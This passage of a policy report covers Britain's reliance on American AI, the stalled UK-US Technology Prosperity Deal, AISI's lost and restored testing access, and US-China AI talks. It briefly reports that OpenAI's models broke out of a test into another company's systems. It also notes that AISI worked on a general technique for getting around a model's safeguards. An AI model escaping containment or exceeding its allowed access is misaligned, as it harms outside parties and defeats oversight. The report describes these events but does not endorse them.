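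Leicht thinks only an allied frontier model would fully protect allied countries if the frontier matters as much as some people fear, but he expects nobody to build one. Governments would have to borrow for a venture with no obvious customers. The engineers would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate on tariffs, intelligence or Ukraine, so the project would be most vulnerable to the United States in the years before it produced any results. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about what the project would take but worries that it becomes a case for doing nothing. The worry is fair, because stored weights and a few thousand processors would protect essential services for less than a thousandth of the money.

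The United States might resist even the smaller coalition. Brookings notes that the State Department's draft letter of August doesn't mention China. Under the draft, partners can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. American officials could apply that wording to a project run from Tokyo and Brussels as easily as to one run from Shanghai.

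## The United Kingdom, 2020 to 2026

Britain shares more intelligence with the United States than almost any other country does, and American developers have often let its officials test new AI models early. But Britain gets nearly all its AI chips and the best models it uses from American companies. DeepMind, the London laboratory that comes closest to being a British frontier developer, has belonged to Google since 2014. British governments have found it hard both to use the alliance to secure dependable access to American technology and to keep some contact with China.

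### The Huawei reversal

In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the radio equipment in Britain's 5G networks. It barred the company from the core, where software routes the traffic, and from sensitive sites. Officials thought they understood the risk better than most because a centre in Banbury had been examining Huawei's code since 2010. Huawei paid for the centre, and British security officials oversaw it. The overseers found serious engineering faults but did not blame the Chinese state for them.

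In May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products with unfamiliar parts, and that the centre could no longer vouch for them. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. Ministers estimated that all the restrictions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

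President Trump claimed credit, while British ministers said they had followed technical advice. Both accounts are partly right. Washington had spent two years warning Britain about spying without getting a ban. After an American rule cut off Huawei's suppliers, Britain's own experts reached the conclusion Washington wanted. Johnson also faced a revolt by 38 Conservative MPs, who had voted in March to remove Huawei. But without the American rule he would have had much less reason to change course within six months, so the case meets the first test of a sphere of influence.

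The Banbury centre could tell the government what was in Huawei's code, but not whether Huawei would still be able to buy chips the next year. Britain has since built a much larger body for testing AI, which has the same limitation.

### China at Bletchley Park

Britain still wanted China involved in talks on AI. In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and invited China over objections from his own party. He argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister, joined the United States, the EU and others in signing a declaration that acknowledged AI could cause catastrophic harm.

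Sunak left China out of a smaller meeting on the second day, where a group of governments and developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain had set up the AI Safety Institute to do this, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China and about 60 other countries supported. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

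### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Starmer and Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. According to *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not commit either government to change its laws or trade rules, or to provide funding. The two sides agreed to work together on research, technical standards and exports of the full stack of chips, data centres and models. The memorandum's operation depends on progress with a separate trade agreement from May 2025. Hogan Lovells asked at the time whether anyone would hold a "kill switch" over the infrastructure, a question that became urgent nine months later.

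American companies announced investments of £31 billion alongside the deal. These pledges are not part of it, and they are harder to add up than the headline suggests. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from a London defence think tank, lists three:

- Microsoft: £22 billion
- Nvidia: £11 billion
- Google: £5 billion

These already come to £38 billion. The most likely explanation is double counting, since Microsoft planned to build with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, and Nvidia could have counted the same chips in its own total. Not all of the money is for new construction, either. Microsoft said about half of its sum would go on its British operations, and Google had started building its data centre in Hertfordshire long before the state visit.

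The American government suspended the deal in December. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that Washington wanted concessions on food safety and on rules for farm and industrial goods, none of which concerns AI. Britain had made the technology deal depend on the trade agreement, so American negotiators could withhold it whenever the trade talks went badly.

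Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides had not completed the deal by late October. Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) describes the deal's revival as partial, with no agreement on Britain's digital services tax or its online safety rules. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and most of the companies that pay it are American. RUSI cites a forecast that the tax will raise £4.4–5.2 billion over the life of the government. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

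Britain has so far kept both the tax and the online safety rules, which counts against the idea that its dependence on American AI lets Washington dictate British policy in general. But it has also gone more than a year without a completed deal, and American pressure continues.

### What the pledges have produced

Stargate UK was the pledge closest to frontier AI. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale said they would install AI processors at several British sites so that OpenAI could run its models there for customers who needed local data processing. OpenAI would consider taking up to 8,000 processors in early 2026 and up to 31,000 later. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026.

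The pause barely increased Britain's exposure to an American cut-off. Stargate UK would have run OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI would have had to obey an order like the June one in Newcastle as well as in Texas. The project would have given Britain more processors, which could in principle have run other models, but only if OpenAI and Nscale agreed.

Ownership also matters more than location for the rest of British capacity. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain has about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, but that only about one fortieth of this, or 0.1% of the world total, is under sovereign British control. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, told MPs that foreign companies operate most of the capacity in Britain through their own control planes, so they or their governments could make the servers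 unusable.

Contracts can't fully solve this. In June 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the French Senate asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never get French citizens' data without French consent, and he said no. He was talking about data, but a contract in Britain is no better protection against an American export order.

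The government wanted 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* judged in 2025 that the country was unlikely to reach that target at the rate it was then building. More American data centres would bring Britain closer to the target and help its companies, but would not change the 0.1%.

### What the £1.1 billion plan buys

The government announced its biggest programme for British AI hardware on 8 June 2026, four days before the American order. The programme is mostly industrial policy for chip designers. Ministers also wanted more control over supply, but they can't have designed the programme in response to an order that nobody had seen. *UK Sovereign AI*, a University of Bristol article, soon presented everything announced that week as a way to prevent anyone abroad from shutting off the UK's AI.

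The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) gives these amounts:

| Part of the plan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | a machine with several kinds of chip for researchers, start-ups and public services, due in 2030 |
| Innovation | £120 million | prototypes and tests of new AI hardware |
| Skills | £80 million | bursaries, doctoral training and outreach in schools |
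| Hardware security | £18 million | research on safer chips |
| Venture fund | up to £150 million | a British Business Bank investment in a fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor |

They add up to £1,118 million, which supports the headline, but some of the money was not new. The UK government's press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, describes £45 million of the skills money as new. The supercomputer budget includes £150 million for buying novel chips, of which the government had already announced £100 million. Excluding earlier commitments, the new money is at most £983 million. The venture fund's share is an investment that the bank hopes to get back.

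The plan is separate from a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which costs the same as the AI machine but is mainly for scientific simulation. It is also separate from the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in promising British companies and gives priority to those working on computing power. The government is doubling the public computing time available to the companies it backs.

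A rough conversion shows the supercomputer's scale. The press release values £320 million at $440 million, or $1.375 to the pound, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the full cost of a large cluster at about $40,000 per processor:

- £750 million × 1.375 = about $1.03 billion
- $1.03 billion ÷ $40,000 = about 25,800 processors

That is about a quarter the size of one of the EU's planned gigafactories and under 5% of the size of Colossus 2 today. Such a machine could run open-weight models for all of central government, but not train a frontier model in 2030.

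The spending on British chips could eventually reduce dependence on Nvidia. The government has reserved £400 million of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips and wants British designs among them. The British start-ups Fractile and Olix have raised more than £320 million between them. However, Britain has no factory that can make leading AI processors. If its start-ups use TSMC, their chips could also be subject to American export law under the foreign direct product rule.

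### Parliament and a new government

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had been examining science diplomacy since April 2025 and was near the end of its inquiry when the order arrived. It published its report, *Science diplomacy*, on 7 July 2026. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the MPs cited the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the later limits on OpenAI's, and warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for technology that its economy and security need.

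The MPs' main complaint was that the government took an "opportunistic approach" to international agreements and risked "substituting activity for strategy", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. They wanted ministers to state realistic ambitions for British capabilities in AI, quantum technology and space, with plans for delivering them. The Technology Prosperity Deal fits their description well, because ministers got a signing ceremony and large investment figures but no promise that British users would keep their access to models.

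*Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, had made a similar criticism before the order. It warned that Britain's fragmented approach was creating dependencies, and called for one strategy that joined research, industrial policy and public purchasing.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He promised to use public procurement to support British industry. He also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet and gave him a role in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports. With a role in both departments, Narayan could in principle connect purchasing to industrial policy in the way the Cambridge researchers wanted.

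Ministers have not aimed for self-sufficiency. Leong, a government whip in the House of Lords, wrote to a fellow peer, Baroness Kidron, that Britain should build resilience where it matters most and that its economy needs the most capable models. Few of the government's critics dispute this, but they question whether it has prepared for losing access to those models.

### The AI Security Institute and its access to American models

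AISI is Britain's best claim to influence over frontier AI. Leading developers let it test their models before release, although no British law requires them to. Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

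The United States benefits from the institute's work in several ways. The institute tests American models at British expense and may find faults that the developer and American testers missed. Its staff can also examine Chinese models, and they tested Kimi K3 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A favourable British assessment may carry more weight with other governments than one from the country selling the model.

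AISI still lost its access in June, when the American order shut out every foreign organisation. Holly's *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal* (2026), an opinion article, says AISI had helped to test Fable and made substantial progress towards a general technique for getting around its safeguards. If Holly's account is right, the institute had been working on the problem that American officials later gave as their reason for the order.

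A second setback followed in September with Mythos 5.1, the first major model that the institute did not get to test before release. Anthropic gave no reason, but it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them.

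There is good evidence for that report. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg. The American official explained that US systems had to be secure before the models were shared with partners, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, but the company had said it was coordinating with the US government over international access.

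The request was for a delay, not a ban like the June order, and American officials could reasonably want to run their own tests first. But a British test is much less useful after release, because the developer can no longer fix a fault before the public has the model. British cyber defenders would also get less warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

The administration dropped the request within three weeks, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with AISI before release without objection from Washington. Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before Politico's story, so the two governments were in contact at the highest level. Nobody has published the reason for the change. American officials may have valued the institute's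 work, developers may have asked for the tests, or Washington may have been moving towards more oversight of AI in general. Two days earlier, its new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

Britain thus has some standing in Washington but no entitlements. The institute's value depends on the access American developers give it, and the American government can end that access by asking them to stop. Washington is less likely to do this if it finds the institute useful. But if Britain threatened to withhold the institute's help during a dispute, it would lose its access to frontier models, while American testers would keep theirs.

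The institute may also distance Britain from Washington. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for international AI regulation just as it regained access. The Trump administration opposes global rules, and a British campaign for them could test how secure that access is.

### Proposals for reducing the dependence

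In October 2026 the advice of the Council for Science and Technology, a body of senior scientists and engineers who advise the prime minister, became public. It had written to Narayan in July that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" that could not shape the technology it used. Koopman's *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (2026) sets out its four recommendations:

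- map the country's AI infrastructure
- make one official responsible for coordinating investment decisions
- strengthen skills, research and access to data
- test British models in public services, including health care and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign systems

The first suggestion, to list which models each hospital and agency uses, is probably the most urgent. The government can't plan a switch without this information, and making the list costs very little. The council also suggested reserving time on national supercomputers for the trials, which would force officials to find out which tasks a weaker model can do before they have to rely on it.

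The council asked ministers to consider an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, had proposed. In November the Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, published a roadmap that also includes a British open-weight model. Britain already has the hardware for a modest version. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the University of Bristol runs, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each with about the same training speed as an H100. At 40% of their rated speed, they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in under three weeks:

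- 5,448 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 = about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second
- 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 2.2 × 10^18 = about 1.5 million seconds, or 18 days

The calculation leaves out the experiments, data and engineers, which are the harder part, and V3 is two years old. A British model would probably be well behind both the American frontier and the newest Chinese open models. Its main advantage would be that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off future versions, as long as Britain kept paying for them.

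*Locked in*, also published in November by the centre-left think tank IPPR, describes two camps. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available. The other would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that others depend on. IPPR leans towards the second but thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone. It recommends managing the dependence on American models by pooling capability with other middle powers, which could together become indispensable.

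IPPR's doubt about a British chokepoint seems justified, although Arm is an obvious candidate. Arm is based in Cambridge and designs processor architectures that Nvidia, Amazon and most phone makers use, and replacing them would take years. Britain has already played a part in restricting them. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its fastest designs to Alibaba because it expected both British and American officials to refuse a licence. But a Japanese company, SoftBank, owns most of Arm, its shares trade in New York, and many of its engineers work in the United States, so Britain would find it very hard to use Arm against Washington.

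Several other proposals rely on partners. The Oxford researchers want a consortium with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to develop advanced models, organised like the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests using the Sovereign AI Fund to support open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth who agree to work together. The fund is far too small for anything at the frontier, since at the same exchange rate it is worth about $690 million, or 0.14% of Leicht's $500 billion estimate for an allied frontier model. It could pay for adapting and maintaining open models, which several countries could then share.

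Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, from October, argues that Britain should help middle powers cooperate on AI. Britain can contribute AISI's testing expertise, which few of the likely partners can match. But it is in a weaker position to organise the cooperation because it is outside the EU, which is spending more on shared data centres and sets its own rules on who can bid.

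### If Washington repeated the June order

A practical way to test all these measures is to imagine that the United States repeated its June order and barred foreigners from its best models, this time after British hospitals, banks and ministries had built them into their daily work. Britain would have different options in the first week than over a year.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | In the first week | Over a year |
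|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal | incomplete | no right to access or consultation | a channel for asking for an exemption |
| £750 million AI supercomputer | due in 2030 | nothing before then | from 2030, room to run open models for public services |
| Sovereign AI Fund | investing in companies | almost nothing | more British suppliers, if the companies succeed and stay |
| Map and trials of British models | recommended | a much faster switch for the most important services | fewer services that only one model can support |
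| British open-weight model | proposed | a weaker fallback that no foreign state controls | useful only with regular updates |
| Pooling with middle powers | proposed | joint protests | shared models and more bargaining power |

These assessments are rough, but the best-funded measures would help least at the start of an interruption. Nothing in the £1.1 billion plan would give a ministry a model to use the next morning. The map and the trials are the cheapest measures and would do the most to shorten an interruption. Britain could finish both within a year or so.

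Isambard-AI could already provide part of a fallback. Moonshot recommends 64 processors for each copy of Kimi K3, so the machine could run up to 85 copies, perhaps enough for central government's essential work. The university runs the machine, so an American cloud company could not cut off access to it. But the government would have to interrupt research to use it, and ministries could connect to it quickly only if they had rehearsed. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* already guarantees some public computing power to AISI and to the unit that runs the Sovereign AI Fund. A similar reserve for emergencies would be a small addition.

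Choosing a model would be harder. An American government that had just restricted its own models might also object to allies moving their public services to Chinese ones. A French model from Mistral or a British one would be safer politically but less capable, which would affect AISI's testers and other cyber defenders first.

Preparation would also help with interruptions that the American government did not cause. A University of Surrey summary of Woodward and Rogoyski's paper notes that some frontier developers depend on huge outside investment, so a service could disappear because its provider ran out of money.

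If Washington refused to let Britain have new chips, that would be far more serious than a repeat of June, and none of the British measures would solve the problem before the 2030s. Washington has shown no sign of doing so, and Britain was among the 18 close allies that the Diffusion Rule exempted from licences.

### Between Pax Silica and China

Britain took part in the launch of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, on 12 December 2025. Three days later American officials confirmed that they had suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. Membership of the coalition evidently did not protect Britain from pressure over food standards. Britain has not signed the treaty for China's WAICO and has little reason to. It doesn't need training places from Beijing, and after the State Department's October statement, signing would put its place in Pax Silica at risk.

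British governments have been stricter about Chinese ownership of technology than about trade. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a factory in Newport, Wales, on national security grounds. RUSI is worried about Britain's reliance on American money but rules out Chinese investment in AI infrastructure as an alternative. Hogan Lovells sees the Technology Prosperity Deal as partly an effort to outpace China, and says its common standards could shut some Chinese companies out of the British and American markets.

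Starmer nevertheless visited Beijing in January 2026, the first British prime minister to do so in eight years. Britain also has no general ban on Chinese AI models. Companies can download Qwen or Kimi and run them on their own servers, and AISI's approach is to test such models. This is sensible for a country that may need an open-weight fallback, but the position would be stronger if the government knew where its own services already use Chinese models.

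The American government could try to change this, as it did with Huawei, but it cannot cut off weights that a British company has already downloaded. It would have to ask Britain to ban them, perhaps in return for access to American models, and the British government would have to decide whether that access was worth losing the fallback.

For now, Britain is close to an American sphere at some layers and outside it at others. It changed its policy on Huawei under American pressure, and its 5G networks should contain no Huawei equipment by the end of 2027. It also could not cheaply replace American chips. But it can still use French and Chinese models, even if they are weaker, and it has so far refused to change its policies on digital taxes and online safety.

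## How the rivalry affects AI development, safety and US–China talks

Britain and other allies can prepare for losing access to AI, but they have little influence over how carefully American and Chinese developers build it. Many people fear that the rivalry makes both sides careless, because a developer that stops to test its models may fall behind one that doesn't. In 2026 the US and China began official talks on the dangers of AI while still competing for the lead.

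### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this fear into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

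A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, µ is 2 and e is 1. The leader has a skill of 1.5 and its rival 1.2, so the rival can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival could win with 0.4, and it would prefer a 40% chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3. The rival would now have to give up all precautions to catch up, which would gain it nothing. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader's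 skill advantage had been 1 or more, it could have taken every precaution.

The average risk over all the skill levels the two teams might have is 42%. For the same µ and e, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

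More teams mean more risk here. If every team's skill is known, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in skill than two teams competing alone. If no team's skill is known, each of the five expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. Knowing more about the teams' skills also tends to raise the risk, because a leader cuts safety when it sees a close rival, and a team that knows it is weak gambles.

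Risk falls when skill matters more. If µ, which measures how much skill matters, doubles to 4, cutting corners makes less difference to who wins, and the risk for two teams that know everything drops from 42% to 23%. Halving the enmity has exactly the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. For example, if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win.

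People can use the model to argue for or against chip controls. If the controls widen the American lead, American developers have more time to be careful. But that makes AI safer only if they use the time for safety work, and controls that make each side more afraid of the other's success would raise e.

The model fits states badly, partly because neither country is a single team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as well as with DeepSeek and Moonshot, so an American company might rush a release because of a competitor in the same city. A government can also require all its companies to test their AI systems, whereas nobody in the model can impose rules.

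The model also has a single finish line, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, developers that fall behind keep going, and any of them could have an accident. Chinese developers have matched American models within three to fourteen months. Not all precautions slow a developer down either, since banks and hospitals want reliable products. These simplifications mean that the percentages are not forecasts, but the model still shows that teams can take large risks even when all of them know the danger and want to avoid it.

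### One race or several

The Trump administration openly wants to win the AI race. It called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disputes this view. In testimony to a House committee, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he said Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Chan describes several races, including races to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put them into robots and vehicles. The Chinese company Unitree, for example, said it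 made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Some of this strategy is a response to shortages. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI in 2025, about 50% more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. A developer with few chips and less money has good reason to work on efficiency. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese views, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". With more chips, Chinese companies might well choose to race for AGI as American companies do.

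Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, makes a related objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), arguing that a lead in one part of AI doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese ones spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology and build AI into machines. Saudi Arabia already has a similar mix, with American chips and a Chinese model.

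The main reply is that a lead in models could grow once AI does most AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that a lead of even a few months could then be decisive. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and research speeds up in the same way for everyone as their models improve. The follower still reaches each stage six months later, but once research is twice as fast, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace in that time, so the gap in ability grows.

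The follower's delay would grow only if the leader had something the follower could not copy. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because even automated researchers need chips for their experiments, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. But followers can learn from published research, distil the leader's models or steal the weights. The leader would also need time and factories to turn better models into military or economic power, and China is strong in manufacturing. Chan and Kahl describe the current competition well, but their account would be a poor guide if research accelerated sharply and American companies could keep the results to themselves.

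### What the rivalry has changed

Politicians and companies often cite China to justify what they already wanted to do. The evidence that rivalry caused a decision is stronger if the decision came soon after a rival's move, went against the decision-maker's other interests, or had details that make sense only as a response to the rival.

China's spending on chips meets this standard. Chan told the committee that the American controls shocked the Chinese state and made chip self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had nearly 41% of it in 2025. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, which mainly changed the speed and scope of the effort.

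The argument that the rivalry drives investment is much weaker for the United States. The largest American technology companies compete mostly with each other for customers, and would probably spend most of what they spend now even if China had no AI industry.

In at least one clear case, a rival affected the timing of releases. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model four days later, though it had already promised the model for about then. Nobody has shown that OpenAI skipped any tests as a result.

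In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to their country's best models. Companies and governments concerned only with winning a race would not have wanted to wait. But rivalry can also slow releases, since Americans worried partly about what China might do with the models.

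It is hard to tell whether rivalry with China is a cause of looser AI regulation in the US or a justification for it. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and soon replaced it with one about American dominance. In December 2025, in an order against state AI laws, he said the US was in a race with adversaries and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome rules. However, his administration has also cut regulation in industries where China is not a serious competitor, and AI companies had commercial reasons to lobby against state laws. The argument has not always persuaded lawmakers, either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, though the ban's supporters had warned that those laws would help China.

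China has kept its own rules and added to them. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes a new government safety framework that warns that AI may develop a self-accelerating trend. But Thorbecke also notes that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. This distrust may be the rivalry's most damaging effect on safety policy, because a proposal that would make sense for both countries looks like a trick when it comes from the country that is ahead.

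Military adoption provides the most direct evidence of the rivalry's effect on AI development. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme's scale and deadline make sense mainly as a response to China, though the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do. The armed forces had received hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports.

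In a January 2026 strategy that described military AI as a race, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. This makes trading safety for speed, as the race model describes, official policy. It also makes it harder for an officer to justify a delay, though it doesn't prove that any unit has skipped a test. China's armed forces are also adopting AI, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell which of their decisions respond to American ones.

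### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed to start official talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks since Trump returned to office. The Biden administration held one session with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

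Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the launch of WAICO (Asia Times, 2026). The United States still had better models and far more computing power, so this is unlikely to be the only reason. American officials had also just seen OpenAI's models break out of a test and into another company's systems.

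China and the United States discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Having trade negotiators handle AI safety brings it to the attention of senior officials, but also makes the talks easier to suspend in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

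Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first detailed texts. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. Both governments announced an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also wanted their armed forces to complete a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

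The US and Chinese accounts of the AI dialogue are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to use "AI".

Neither list is a treaty, and both leave out how the channel would work. Bessent wanted each government to warn the other quickly if one of its country's models was involved in a serious incident. Neither government has said publicly which officials would run the channel or how they would respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert. If a Chinese model broke into an American bank, officials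 in Beijing would have to decide whether the incident qualified and then whether to disclose it.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Their view seems fair, since even a voluntary channel is better than having to find a contact during a crisis.

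### Shenzhen, and what exists in writing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Earlier that month, Bessent had said the AI dialogue was under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The official Chinese report on the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

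| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | in the White House fact sheet, with the next meeting by November | in the Foreign Ministry's list, with the next meeting in November |
| Incident channel (September) | in the same fact sheet | in the same list |
| AI safety in general (November) | Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" | Xinhua: Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
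| Military AI (November) | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved | not in Xinhua's report |

The agreement on military AI, potentially the most important result, rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it first as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then as not letting AI act by itself in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile, but the second might not cover either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

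Two years earlier, in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that is better documented. They agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems willing to make limited arrangements with Xi but not to accept rules that an international body might enforce. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

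### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

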